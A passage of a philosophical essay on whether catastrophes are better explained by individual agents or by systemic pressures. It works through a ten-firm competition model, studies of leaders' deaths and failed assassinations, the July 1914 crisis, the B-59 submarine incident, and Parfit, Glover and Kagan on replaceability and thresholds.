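In *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), Christian List and Peter Menzies defend higher-level causes by treating a cause as a difference-maker, which means that in the situations most similar to the actual one, the effect occurs when the cause is present and does not occur when it is absent. Whether a general fact or a particular one is the difference-maker depends on how sensitive the effect is to the details.

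Of the 1,024 possible combinations of firms that speed and firms that hold back, 386 contain at least six speeding firms, and the catastrophe happens in all 386. The table applies List and Menzies' test to three cases.

| What happened | Did it matter that at least six firms sped? | Did it matter that these particular firms all sped? |
|---|---|---|
| All ten sped | Yes | No, because nine would have been enough |
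| Six sped, and nobody would have replaced a firm that stopped | Yes | Yes |
| Six sped, and another firm would have replaced one that stopped | Yes | No |

In the rows where the two answers differ, the general fact made the difference and the particular facts did not, which is the reverse of what the exclusion argument claims. Both made a difference only in the middle row. So either kind of fact can exclude the other, or neither may do so, depending on the facts of the case.

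This is a stronger defence of the general description than Jackson and Pettit's, but it raises a difficulty for Critch's claim that the two attributions never conflict. In his agent-focused attribution, each of many agents "played a significant role". If all ten firms speed, each is a cause under the NESS test, but none makes the difference in List and Menzies' sense. Both attributions can then be true only if "cause" means something weaker for the individual firms than for the industry.

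List and Kai Spiekermann applied this approach to social science in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science* (2013). Methodological individualists explain political events by individuals and their interactions. Holists think some explanations need states, institutions, cultures or other social properties. List and Spiekermann agree with the individualists about what exists, accepting that if two societies were alike in every individual and every interaction, their institutions would be alike too. But they deny that an account of the individuals always captures what matters for an explanation.

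They think the individualist's method falls short when many different combinations of individual attitudes and behaviour can make up the same social condition, and the condition has the same effect in each case. An account of one combination then misses that the others would have had the same effect. The holist's method falls short when the effect depends on the particular combination, because the social condition alone cannot explain why this effect occurred rather than another. They illustrate the distinction with ethnic conflict, social networks and international relations.

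The ten-firm example can fall on either side of this line. If the catastrophe would cost each firm less than 2, every firm that calculates its profits will speed, so an investigator can ignore who runs them. If it would cost each firm 20, with the same gain from speeding, either five firms or all ten could speed. The investigator then has to find out what the managers expected of each other and perhaps who decided first. A court ruling that made firms compensate their victims could move an industry across the line.

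List and Spiekermann's test doesn't specify how much the individuals may vary. The incentive to speed leads to catastrophe with any ten managers who care only about their own firm's profit, but not with ten who count a rival's loss at a quarter of their own, which is just enough to make each of them hold back. An individualist can therefore say that selfish managers were the cause, and a holist can answer that competition keeps unselfish managers from getting or keeping the job. To find out which is right, someone would have to examine how these firms choose managers and what happened to the unselfish ones.

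### Causes held in reserve

Even if competition would have caused the catastrophe anyway, it may not have been the actual cause. Pettit illustrates this in *Functional Explanation and Virtual Selection* (1996) with a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. The posts would push the ball back if it strayed, but it never does, so it never touches them. The posts explain why the ball's path is hard to disturb, while the ball's own motion explains why it took that path.

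Competition can be enough to produce a catastrophe without contributing to the one that occurs. Suppose the managers of all ten competing firms are vain and rush because they want to be famous, without ever looking at the profits. If they had been modest, they would have studied the profits and rushed anyway. The catastrophe would have happened either way, but vanity produced it. A drought, by contrast, contributes to the fire that actually burns by drying the wood. To show that competition contributed in the same way, an investigator would need evidence that it influenced the actual decisions, such as managers moving a release date after hearing about a rival's plans, or careful firms going out of business early and leaving only reckless ones.

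The distinction also limits how much tolerance between explanations can achieve. Uskali Mäki's *Explanatory Ecumenism and Economics Imperialism* (2002) examines whether Jackson and Pettit's position helps with the dispute over economics expanding into subjects that other social scientists regard as their own. An economist might explain why people keep promises by self-interest, and a sociologist by social norms. Both can be right if people follow norms without thinking and self-interest would take over if the norms weakened. But if the economist claims that people were calculating their advantage all along and the sociologist denies it, they disagree about what happened, and calling one explanation coarse and the other fine does not resolve the disagreement.

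### Why a war at all, and why in that month

Other disagreements disappear once each side states its question in full. One example is a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, which the philosopher Alan Garfinkel made famous in his field. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton said that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of, say, grocery shops. Both questions use the same words, but they contrast his behaviour with different alternatives.

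*Understanding interests and causal explanation* builds a general model on this idea. In the model, an explanation shows why one thing happened instead of another by citing what would have made the difference between them. Its author wanted to use the model to resolve controversies about explanation in social studies of science, including one over explanations that cite people's interests.

Individual and systemic explanations of a war can answer different questions. To explain why a European war began in the summer of 1914 instead of the following spring, people cite the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June and the decisions governments made in July. To explain why the great powers went to war at all, instead of staying at peace for another generation, they are more likely to cite alliances, armaments and mobilization plans.

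Both explanations can be true at once. Suppose an arms race creates a 20 percent chance of war each year, spread evenly over the months. The chance of war within ten years is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent, while the chance that war starts in any particular month of peace is less than 2 percent. The arms race explains very well why war broke out within the decade, but is a very poor explanation of why it began in a particular month. If a bodyguard had stopped the assassination that set off the war, that month might have passed peacefully, but the chance of war in the following ten years would still have been 89 percent.

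Van Bouwel and Weber (2008), in *A pragmatist defense of non-relativistic explanatory pluralism in history and social science*, distinguish pluralism about questions from pluralism about the answers to a single question. Someone who says that the assassination explains why the war began in a particular month, and the arms race explains why it happened at all, is a pluralist about questions. Van Bouwel and Weber's own argument for pluralism starts from what an inquirer wants to know. Critch appears to be a pluralist about answers, because he offers both of his attributions as explanations of the same event, the end of humanity. Pluralism about answers is harder to defend, because two answers to one question can contradict each other.

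### Where the two explanations conflict

Suppose exactly six of the ten firms sped, and one of them was Firm A. A prosecutor says that Firm A made the difference, because five firms would not have been enough to cause the catastrophe. The firm's lawyer says that if Firm A had held back, Firm G would have taken its customers and sped in its place. They can agree that Firm A sped, that six firms were enough and that the incentive to speed influenced all of them. Every cause they cite may be real. But they disagree about whether the catastrophe would have happened if Firm A had held back.

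Neither of the methods that reconciled other explanations works here. The prosecutor and the lawyer disagree about Firm G, so they are not describing the same facts at different levels of detail. They are also asking the same question, about the same catastrophe, the same year and the same change to Firm A's behaviour.

A different theory of causation won't settle the matter either. *Applying Alex Broadbent's Reverse Counterfactual Theory* (Hanssen, 2025) analyses the outbreak of the First World War using Broadbent's theory, which requires that the cause would not have happened without the effect. The usual test requires that the effect would not have happened without the cause. Without the catastrophe, at most five firms would have sped, so the fact that at least six sped meets Broadbent's requirement. It is less clear whether Firm A's speeding meets it, because Firm A might have been one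 of the five. The test also doesn't depend on what Firm G would have done in Firm A's place. The prosecutor and the lawyer could accept Broadbent's theory, agree on every cause and still disagree about whether stopping Firm A would have helped.

Both explanations can be partly true if it is uncertain whether another firm would have replaced Firm A. Suppose there was a 60 percent chance that Firm G would have done so. By holding back, Firm A would have lowered the probability of catastrophe from 100 to 60 percent, so its choice made a difference of 40 percentage points. If the chance of replacement had been 90 percent, the difference would have been 10 points. Each point added to the chance of replacement strengthens the systemic explanation and weakens the individual one by the same amount.

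Two historians can give identical accounts of the events of July 1914 and still disagree about how dangerous Europe was. One may say that without the assassination, a general war would have broken out by the summer of 1920 anyway, and the other that Europe would probably have stayed at peace until then. If the first believes the risk of war was 20 percent a year, the chance of war over those six years is 74 percent. If the second believes it was 2 percent a year, the chance is 11 percent.

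Some claims that sound contradictory are about different numbers of agents. Critch warns that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company may not stop a harmful process, yet he calls both kinds of intervention "arguably necessary", including changing what agents want. These positions are consistent because his agent-focused remedy is to change the preferences of all the agents. In the ten-firm example, if each firm would lose less than 2 from the catastrophe, five firms that refuse to speed on principle will prevent it, but four will not, because the other six will speed anyway.

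## Whether replacing the individuals changes the outcome: evidence from leaders and wars

The prosecutor and the lawyer who disagreed about Firm A could settle the matter if they could rerun the year with a more careful manager in charge. That is impossible, but accidents involving national leaders sometimes come close. A president dies of a heart attack, or a bomb goes off minutes after its target has left the room. The country keeps the same neighbours, army and economy while its leader changes or narrowly survives. Individual explanations gain support if a change of leader tends to change what happens next, and systemic explanations gain support if it makes no difference.

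War is an obvious subject for this test because people have argued for generations about whether leaders cause it. Tolstoy thought that history's famous figures had no real influence on events, and that nobody could ever settle the question. The military historian John Keegan, by contrast, wrote that the political history of the twentieth century lay in the biographies of six men, including Lenin, Hitler and Churchill.

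### Waltz's three levels

In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz sorted explanations of war into three levels. Some thinkers blame individuals, whether particular leaders or human nature in general. Others blame the way some states are organized, for example as dictatorships. A third group blames the international system, which has no government above the states to stop them from fighting. Waltz thought that we need the first two levels to explain why a particular war began, and the third to explain why wars keep happening.

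He called the system a permissive cause, because wars occur when nothing prevents them. This is a weaker claim than saying that the system makes war likely. In a forest, a drought makes fires likely, whereas the lack of a fire brigade only means that nobody will put them out. The lack of a world government is like the lack of a fire brigade. Europe had no world government in 1880 either, so the lack of one can't explain why a great war was more likely in 1914. Someone who says that the system made a war likely needs to identify a condition that raised the risk, such as an arms race.

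Removing a leader leaves the state and the international system as they were. Changing a state's constitution affects both who reaches the top and how much they can do there. But there is only one international system, so researchers cannot compare it with another from the same year. They therefore have much better evidence about leaders than about the system, which makes it hard to test whether the system matters more.

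### When leaders die by chance

Most changes of leader are poor tests of whether leaders matter, because whatever removed the old leader may also affect what happens under the new one. Voters tend to re-elect governments during booms, for example, and coups are rarer when growth is high. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, the economists Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The Australian prime minister Harold Holt drowned while skin-diving, and Sri Lanka's Don Stephen Senanayake died after a horse threw him. The economy presumably had nothing to do with either death.

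Their data cover 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They analyzed 57 of these deaths. They excluded the 28 assassinations, because political trouble can lead to them, and 20 other deaths, mostly for lack of growth figures.

For each leader's death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with that in the five years after. They tested whether growth shifted more than usual in either direction. They did not expect an overall rise or fall, since a country may lose a good leader or a bad one, and the average change was almost zero. Their measure, *J*, divides the squared changes in growth around the deaths by the squared changes expected from ordinary fluctuations. If leaders have no influence, *J* should be about 1.

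| Leaders who died | Number | *J* | Probability of a result at least this strong if leaders had no influence (two tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 6% and 2% |
| In office for at least two years | 47 | 1.39 | 4% and 0.4% |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 2% and 4% |
| Democrats | 22 | 1.00 | 46% and 11% |

The effect disappeared in a repeat calculation that dated each leader's death five or six years earlier, as it should if the deaths caused it.

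The size of the effect can be calculated from *J*. Let *σ* be the typical yearly fluctuation in a country's growth, *T* the number of years in each average, and *ρ* the correlation between a leader's quality and the successor's. Let *θ* be the extra growth under a leader who is one standard deviation better than average. Then *J* = 1 + *Tθ*²(1 − *ρ*)/*σ*². If *σ* is 6 percentage points, *T* is 5 and *ρ* is zero, a *J* of 1.31 gives a *θ* of about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over twenty years, that much extra growth makes an economy about a third larger than it would otherwise have been.

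For autocrats alone, *θ* is 2.1 points. Growth changed sharply after the deaths of nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, but Jones and Olken found no clear effect for fifteen who ruled with them. They conclude, as the sociologist Max Weber had suggested, that leaders matter when institutions are weak. This partly supports Luke Kemp, who blames catastrophes on "unchecked power", since a leader's character seems to matter most when nothing checks the leader. But whether anything does depends on the state, which is Waltz's second level, so how much an individual explanation can explain may depend on the system.

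These comparisons rest on small groups and could easily miss a modest effect among 22 democrats. The problem is worse for war. Jones and Olken found no unusual changes in civil or international conflict after leaders died, but they warn that conflicts may be too rare for their method to detect an effect. Suppose 5 percent of countries ordinarily go to war in any five-year period. About three of the 57 would then do so whoever was in charge. If a change of leader doubled the risk, about six would, but that difference could easily be chance. The study is therefore good evidence that leaders can change a national economy, but very little evidence either way about whether they cause wars.

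This evidence also does not identify which leaders made the difference. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate the contribution to economic growth of each national leader since 1950 and found that few had a statistically significant one. They had reached a similar result in *Shrinking dictators*. As New York University's Development Research Institute summarizes that paper in *Our Research*, even if leaders affect growth, the average growth rate under a leader is mostly uninformative about that leader's contribution.

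By Jones and Olken's figures, if growth fluctuates by 6 points from year to year, luck alone moves a five-year average by about 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 points for a typical difference between leaders. Leaders then account for only about a quarter of the variation in five-year averages. If a country grows 4 points faster than its norm for five years, the best guess is that its leader added about 1 point. Chinese growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent after his death. Jones and Olken think Mao is plausibly to blame for the difference but admit that such associations may be coincidences.

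We can therefore know that individuals matter without being able to identify which ones mattered. This is a difficulty for individual explanations of catastrophes, which usually name a specific person.

### Assassins who missed

On 8 November 1939 a bomb that the carpenter Georg Elser had hidden in a Munich beer hall exploded 13 minutes after Hitler left. Political conditions may explain why somebody wanted to kill him, but they don't explain why he left before the bomb exploded.

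In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken studied the assassinations they had previously excluded. They collected 298 attempts on the lives of national leaders from 1875 to 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. They compared successful attempts with failed ones because countries where someone tries to kill the leader differ from countries where nobody does. Whether a serious attempt killed the leader was largely a matter of chance, so the failed attempts show roughly what would have happened without the death.

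Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed, and the change tended to last. The deaths of democratic leaders had no comparable effect on institutions, which fits the earlier finding about growth. Assassinations had a limited effect on wars. They tended to intensify small conflicts, and there was weaker evidence that they shortened large ones.

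This comparison isolates the effect of replacing a leader less well than the one based on natural deaths, because an assassination may also enrage the leader's supporters or frighten the successor. A failed attempt may give the survivor a reason to arrest opponents. If autocrats who survive become harsher, part of the 13-point difference comes from their harshness rather than from the deaths of the others. The study gives a good estimate of the difference between successful and failed assassinations, but it can't separate the effect of changing the leader from the shock of the killing.

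An average over many countries also doesn't settle what would have happened without one particular person. Goertz and Levy (2005), in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, quote the political scientist John Mueller's list of ways Hitler might never have led Germany into war. British gas might have killed him in 1918, or influenza in 1919, or the police in 1923, when they shot the man marching beside him during his failed putsch. Mueller thinks that without Hitler the Second World War in Europe would probably not have happened, because no other conditions required it. Agreeing with him requires believing that any other likely German leader would have been less willing to risk a war. Historians have to assess that claim from what those particular politicians said and did in the 1930s.

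### Who decided what in July 1914

On 28 June 1914, in Sarajevo, Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie. Within six weeks Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia, France and Britain were at war. Historians know most of the important decisions in between, and who made them.

In Vienna, the chief of staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, had long wanted to attack Serbia and saw his chance. Emperor Franz Joseph and his foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, agreed. In early July, Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised German support. They expected Russia to back down, as it had in a similar crisis in 1909, but that humiliation had made Russia's leaders determined not to back down again. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. In St Petersburg the next day, Tsar Nicholas II approved mobilizing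 the whole Russian army, then cancelled the order that evening after a telegram from Wilhelm. On 30 July his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, persuaded him to order it again. Germany then declared war on Russia and France.

The German historian Fritz Fischer, in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961), put most of the responsibility on Germany's leaders, who encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia and knowingly risked a much larger war. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark spreads the responsibility over several capitals, including Belgrade and Paris, and rejects the search for a single guilty party. Neither account implies that other people in the same positions would have done the same. But Fischer also traced Germany's policy to ambitions that many of its officials, officers and industrialists shared. If he was right, another chancellor from the same circles might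 have taken the same risk, and the explanation belongs at Waltz's second level, the internal makeup of states.

A systemic explanation starts with the situation any German chancellor would have faced in 1914. Germany lay between two hostile powers, France and Russia, which were allies. The Schlieffen Plan was to defeat France before Russia could deploy its full strength, so Russian preparations for war threatened to make the plan unworkable. Once Russia mobilized, German generals thought that every day of negotiation reduced their chances of winning. Mobilizing the German army also practically meant war, because the plan began with an invasion.

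The powers had also made each other more dangerous by trying to protect themselves. France paid for railways that would carry Russian troops towards Germany faster, hoping this would make the German government more cautious. German generals instead concluded that the Schlieffen Plan would stop working by about 1917, and that if there had to be a war, they should fight it soon. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, who describes this in a chapter of Goertz and Levy's edited volume, thinks French deterrence encouraged the invasion it was supposed to prevent.

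But many of these conditions resulted from earlier decisions. In Lebow's account, France and Germany might not have become lasting enemies if the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck had dissuaded his king from annexing Alsace-Lorraine after the war of 1870–71. If Bismarck's successors had treated Russia better, it might have had no reason to ally with France. Leaders a generation earlier could still have shaped the alliances that leaders in 1914 had to take as given. Whether the war counts as a product of the system or of individuals therefore depends partly on how far back the explanation begins.

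### Whether another spark would have served

Princip nearly missed his chance. That morning another conspirator had thrown a bomb at Franz Ferdinand's car, but it rolled off the folded roof and exploded under the next one. The archduke insisted on visiting a wounded officer in hospital. On the way, his driver was following the cars ahead into the wrong street when General Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, told him to stop and back up, and the car stopped at the corner where Princip was standing.

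Lebow concludes that there would have been no war in the summer of 1914 if any of several small things had gone differently. It is harder to know whether another incident would soon have started one anyway. *A Streetcar Named Sarajevo* (2003), by the political scientist William Thompson, points to the many rivalries among European states around 1914, which fed into one another and made events like the assassination likely. The title alludes to a remark by McGeorge Bundy, the American national security adviser, that Pleikus were like streetcars, because if he missed one, he could catch the next. He was referring to a 1965 attack on a barracks at Pleiku in Vietnam, which he had used to argue for bombing the North.

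Two other contributors to Goertz and Levy's volume also doubt that the assassination mattered as much as Lebow thinks. Jack Levy argues that German leaders who expected their military position to worsen would have created another pretext while they still could. Paul Schroeder asks instead what would have kept Europe at peace, and argues that its leaders would have found it almost impossible to do everything necessary.

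Lebow replies that few other incidents could have had the same effects as the assassination at Sarajevo. The murder of an heir outraged the Austrian and German emperors, and Austrian leaders thought they would look weak if they did not respond with force. Bethmann Hollweg believed he couldn't fight without the support of Germany's Social Democrats, and the crisis allowed him to present the war as a defence against Russia. Neither he nor the kaiser wanted to be responsible for a European war, but the crisis let them start by promising to support an ally, and by the end of July they had convinced themselves that Russia was to blame. An obviously invented pretext might not have persuaded the Social Democrats or the two men themselves.

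The assassination also removed the most important opponent of war in Vienna. Franz Ferdinand had warned that a war with Russia could destroy the Habsburgs, the Romanovs or both, and he wanted peace so that he could reorganize the empire when he inherited it. The historian Samuel Williamson has asked what would have happened if Potiorek, who belonged to the war party, had died that day instead. Lebow thinks that Franz Ferdinand and the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, would both have urged restraint. Because the two rarely agreed, their shared advice would have carried unusual weight with the emperor.

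This replacement test is ingenious because the terrorists, alliances and armies stay the same and only the victim changes. But the result depends on Lebow's judgment of what an elderly emperor and a weak foreign minister would have done. Unlike the studies of leaders' deaths, the test has no control group. It also changes two things at once, because with Potiorek as the victim, Austria-Hungary keeps an advocate of peace and has less to avenge.

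Earlier crises provide some evidence of how likely a Balkan crisis was to start a great war. Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia in 1908 almost led to a war, and its leaders considered attacking Serbia three times in 1912 and 1913 but decided against it each time. If each of these four crises had a 50 percent chance of starting a great war, Europe had only a 6 percent chance of avoiding one. If each had a 20 percent chance, Europe had a 41 percent chance of avoiding one. So either an ordinary Balkan crisis was not very dangerous, or something had changed by 1914.

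Lebow thinks circumstances had changed by 1914, largely by coincidence. Italy seized Tripoli from the Ottoman Empire in 1911, and Serbia and its neighbours used the Ottomans' weakness to start the Balkan wars, which doubled Serbia's population and territory. Serbia's gains frightened Austria-Hungary's leaders just when Russia's new railways were frightening Germany's. If the Balkan wars had happened a few years earlier, he argues, Germany would probably not have encouraged Austria-Hungary to fight.

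He also thinks the danger might have passed. By 1917, Germany's generals would have had to abandon the Schlieffen Plan and perhaps adopt a defensive strategy, which would have removed their reason to attack first. Franz Joseph died in 1916, and Franz Ferdinand's plans for Hungary might have kept the empire too busy to attack anyone. Levy starts from the same military forecast but reaches the opposite conclusion, because he expects people to take an opportunity when they can see it disappearing.

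Thompson and Lebow disagree largely about how often a suitable spark would have come along in those three years. Balkan crises were clearly common, so Thompson is right that sparks were frequent if any such crisis would do. Lebow requires an incident that would anger two emperors, satisfy German socialists and remove Vienna's leading opponent of war, which was much rarer.

The four earlier crises count against the claim that any spark would have been enough. But they don't show that Lebow's list is right, because he compiled it from the one crisis that did lead to war, and some features of that crisis may not have been necessary. In her Sarajevo lecture *Was World War I Inevitable?*, the historian MacMillan (2014) advised people not to start by assuming that it was. This is sensible advice, but it would also be a mistake to conclude that the war was an accident because the archduke's death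 resulted from a mishap in traffic. Existing conditions may still have made war likely.

### An officer aboard submarine B-59

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union sent four submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American destroyers found one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans didn't know about the torpedo. The crew were exhausted, in stifling heat, and out of contact with Moscow.

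Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine B-59, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought a war might already have started and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In the usual version, Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, refused to agree and calmed Savitsky down. Arkhipov just happened to be travelling on B-59 and not on one of the other three submarines. After the story became widely known in 2002, many people credited him with preventing a nuclear war.

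The evidence for the reported order is mainly Orlov's memory, which he made public decades later. Some other veterans of the flotilla doubted it, and accounts differ on whether Arkhipov persuaded Savitsky or Savitsky calmed down by himself. It is also unclear whether the rules gave Arkhipov a veto, as popular versions often claim. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov described a different danger. He said that American aircraft fired near B-59 after it surfaced, and that a captain who mistook this for an attack could have dived and fired back.

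The other submarines provide a rough test of whether replacing Arkhipov would have changed the outcome. In the following days, American ships also forced B-36 and B-130 to the surface, and neither fired its nuclear torpedo, even though Arkhipov was not aboard either one. This suggests that an ordinary captain would probably have held back as well. But two submarines are too few to show that the risk was small. If each captain had a 20 percent chance of firing, there would still have been a 64 percent chance that neither fired.

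If Orlov's account is accurate, Arkhipov may have prevented a nuclear explosion, but two governments had created the situation he faced. The Soviet government had put nuclear weapons on submarines it could barely contact, and the American navy was trying to force those submarines to the surface without knowing what they carried. A calmer crew makes a single encounter less dangerous but does not change how many such encounters governments create.

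Suppose a crisis leads to twenty such encounters, each with a 2 percent chance of a nuclear launch. The chance of at least one launch is then 33 percent. If navies halve the risk of each encounter by choosing calmer officers, the total falls to 18 percent. If governments instead halve the number of encounters, it also falls to about 18 percent. On these figures, it would be a mistake to prefer one remedy because it seems to address a deeper cause. But choosing calmer officers only works if they have time to think. In the "flash war" stories that Critch tells in the same essay as the Production Web, automated forces escalate too quickly for someone like Arkhipov to intervene.

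### Why a change of leader can mislead

Chance deaths usually replace one leader at a time, but several people made the decisions of July 1914. A more cautious Bethmann Hollweg might have made no difference if Conrad and Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, had still got the war they wanted by another route, just as one firm's restraint may make no difference if its nine competitors keep speeding. That would not mean leaders were unimportant, because caution in Vienna, Berlin and St Petersburg together might have kept the peace. The chance death of a single leader can't test that possibility.

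A more serious problem is that the system that produced the old leader usually produces the new one too, so successors are not a random sample of people. Suppose that in a crisis, a hawkish leader has a 30 percent chance of starting a war and a dovish one has a 5 percent chance, but the country promotes only hawks. When one hawk dies and another takes over, the risk remains 30 percent. A researcher who studied a hundred such deaths would conclude that leaders make no difference, although putting a dove in office would reduce the risk to 5 percent.

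Jones and Olken acknowledge this. In their formula, when *ρ* is 1, successive leaders are equally good or bad and *J* is 1, however large *θ* is. If *ρ* were 0.75, their *J* of 1.31 would mean that *θ* was about 3 percentage points instead of 1.5. Their estimate is therefore likely to be too low if leaders usually resemble their predecessors. The lack of a visible effect in democracies is also ambiguous. Parliaments and courts may restrain whoever wins, or voters may keep choosing similar people when an outsider would behave quite differently.

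If a country that promotes only hawks goes to war, both explanations are right, because the war depends on the leader's character and that character depends on the system of promotion. Replacing the leader with whoever is next in line tests whether the war depended on something peculiar to that leader, but not whether it depended on traits the two leaders share. To test the second possibility, a researcher would need to find a leader who came to power by some unusual route and compare that leader's decisions with those of people who rose in the normal way.

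The governments of 1914 included leaders who had been promoted and leaders who had inherited their positions. Lebow reports that some members of the German general staff doubted that they could win but clung to the Schlieffen Plan because they were collectively committed to the offensive. If Moltke had died that spring, his successor would probably have come from the same staff and shared that commitment. Franz Ferdinand was heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne because of his birth and the deaths of relatives, and had not needed to impress a war party. Inheritance selects less strictly for opinions than promotion does, so an heir's death may change a country's policy more than a general's, even if the general has more say in whether it goes to war.

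## Interventions that change the agents

When chance removes a leader, the successor usually comes from the same circles. People who want to prevent a catastrophe can intervene deliberately. They can try to change what agents want, remove dangerous agents, persuade agents to refuse to take part, or hold them responsible for the harm they do. An individual explanation supports all of these interventions, but competition can undo each of them.

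### How much goodwill ten firms need

In the ten-firm example, a firm that speeds gains 2 and its nine rivals lose 9 in total, so a manager holds back if the weight *w* she gives to a rival's loss, compared with her own, is above about 0.22. Five managers like this are enough to prevent the catastrophe, even if the other five are completely selfish.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls this kind of solution "sufficient altruism". He also describes three other motives that could help: trustworthiness, reluctance to be a free-rider, and the habit of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Reluctance to free-ride only works if people already expect many others to do their share, so it is a weak motive in an industry where firms expect each other to speed. Altruism doesn't depend on that expectation, because a firm that speeds imposes a loss of 9 on its rivals whatever they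 do.

But even a very kind manager may speed if she thinks small harms don't count. In one of Parfit's examples, many fishermen share a lake. Each fisherman who doesn't restrict his catch gets more fish, but he lowers the total catch by much more than he gains. The loss to any one neighbour is trivial, so the fishermen believe they are doing nothing wrong, and they end up unable to feed their children. A manager who cared about each rival as much as herself could make the same mistake by disregarding any loss as small as 1, and teaching her to add up small losses would then help more than improving her motives.

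Competition may also remove the managers who were persuaded to change. A restrained firm always earns 3 less than a speeding one. Suppose all ten firms start restrained, but in each round every restrained firm has a one in five chance of being replaced by a speeding one.

| Round | Restrained firms expected to remain | Chance that fewer than five remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 11% |
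| 3 | 5.1 | 35% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 61% |

The expected number falls below five in the fourth round. Stronger convictions would not help, because a firm that holds back earns the same whether its manager's *w* is 0.3 or 0.9. To keep the expected number at five, somebody would have to convert one speeding firm every round until the competition ended. But the replacement rate of a fifth is an assumption, and it could be close to zero in a market with plenty of slack.

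Dismissing dangerous managers achieves little unless firms also change how they recruit, because the effect depends on who replaces them. If all ten firms hired new managers from a pool in which 30 percent were careful, the chance of getting at least five careful ones would be 15 percent. That chance would rise to 83 percent if 60 percent of the pool were careful.

### "If I don't, someone worse will"

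Someone who cannot change an industry can still refuse to work in it. The usual objection is that somebody else will do the work. Glover (1975) observed in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* that most people are reluctant to take this objection seriously, although it is very hard to dispute if one judges decisions by their consequences.

In a standard case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a chemist named George is considering a job in chemical weapons research, which he thinks is wrong. If he declines, a chemist with fewer scruples will take it. Suppose George would do 60 units of harm in the job by working slowly, while his replacement would do 100. If the chance of a replacement is 90 percent, George's refusal raises the expected harm from 60 to 90. If the chance is 30 percent, his refusal lowers the expected harm to 30. At 60 percent, the expected harm is the same whether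 or not he takes the job.

This calculation assumes that George can keep working slowly. An employer who could easily replace him if he refused the job could probably also replace him for working slowly. If so, taking the job may only delay the harm until his manager notices. People who want a job for other reasons also have a motive to exaggerate how much worse the next candidate would be.

Replaceability reduces the credit for good work as well. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online glossary, gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Since another surgeon would probably have taken the job, she has saved fewer than 100 additional lives. But the glossary cautions that it is often unclear how far replaceability applies. One reason is that a replacement usually leaves another job. If George's replacement came from a rival weapons laboratory that could not fill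 the gap, George's refusal would leave the two laboratories with one fewer chemist in total.

Parfit uses two rescue cases to show why it matters whether a replacement is available. In the first, four people standing on a platform can save a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth person is ready to step in if one of the four leaves. One of the four could save ten people elsewhere. She should go, because the miners will live anyway. In the second, nobody can take her place. She should stay, even if she could save fifty people elsewhere, because all hundred miners would die if she left.

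Parfit thought that replaceable people can still be at fault for what they do. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shooter makes a difference to whether he dies. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that each still acts wrongly, as one of a group who together kill him. He withdrew the appeal to groups four years later in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988). He now thought it enough to ask what each person had reason to expect from his own act. If neither shooter knew about the other, each had every reason to think he was killing someone, so both are as blameworthy as a successful murderer.

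The revised view is more lenient towards someone who knows for certain that another person will do the same harm. By that standard, a manager has a better excuse the more certain she is that her rivals will speed, which gives her a reason to believe that they will.

### Whether one refusal can matter

A single refusal can seem pointless even if nobody takes the refuser's place, because one contribution looks too small to matter. Glover answers with an example in which a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a plate of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every plate, no villager can notice the effect of any one bandit, but together they take all the food. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's essay, he concludes that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm, here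 equal to one whole lunch.

This reasoning applies to the damage that speeding does to public trust, since each firm that stops speeding spares its rivals 9 in total, but not to the catastrophe, which has a sharp threshold. Glover distinguishes thresholds like this, such as those in elections, from cases in which each act adds an amount too small to notice.

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) deals with thresholds by calculating expected harm. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases have no effect, but one in every 25 causes 25 more birds to be reared and slaughtered. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold should therefore expect to add one bird on average. If the bird's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it, he should buy something else.

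Budolfson (2018) rejects this reply in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* because one person's expected effect can be far smaller than the average effect. The ten-firm example can support either the reply or Budolfson's objection, depending on what the rivals are likely to do. Suppose the catastrophe would cause other people a total loss of 1,000, an average of 100 per firm. A firm's choice to speed triggers the catastrophe only if exactly five of the other nine also speed.

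| Chance that each rival speeds | Chance that exactly five of the nine speed | Expected harm to others from tipping the balance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 246 |
| 70% | 17% | 172 |
| 90% | 0.7% | 7 |
| 99% | 0.0001% | 0.001 |

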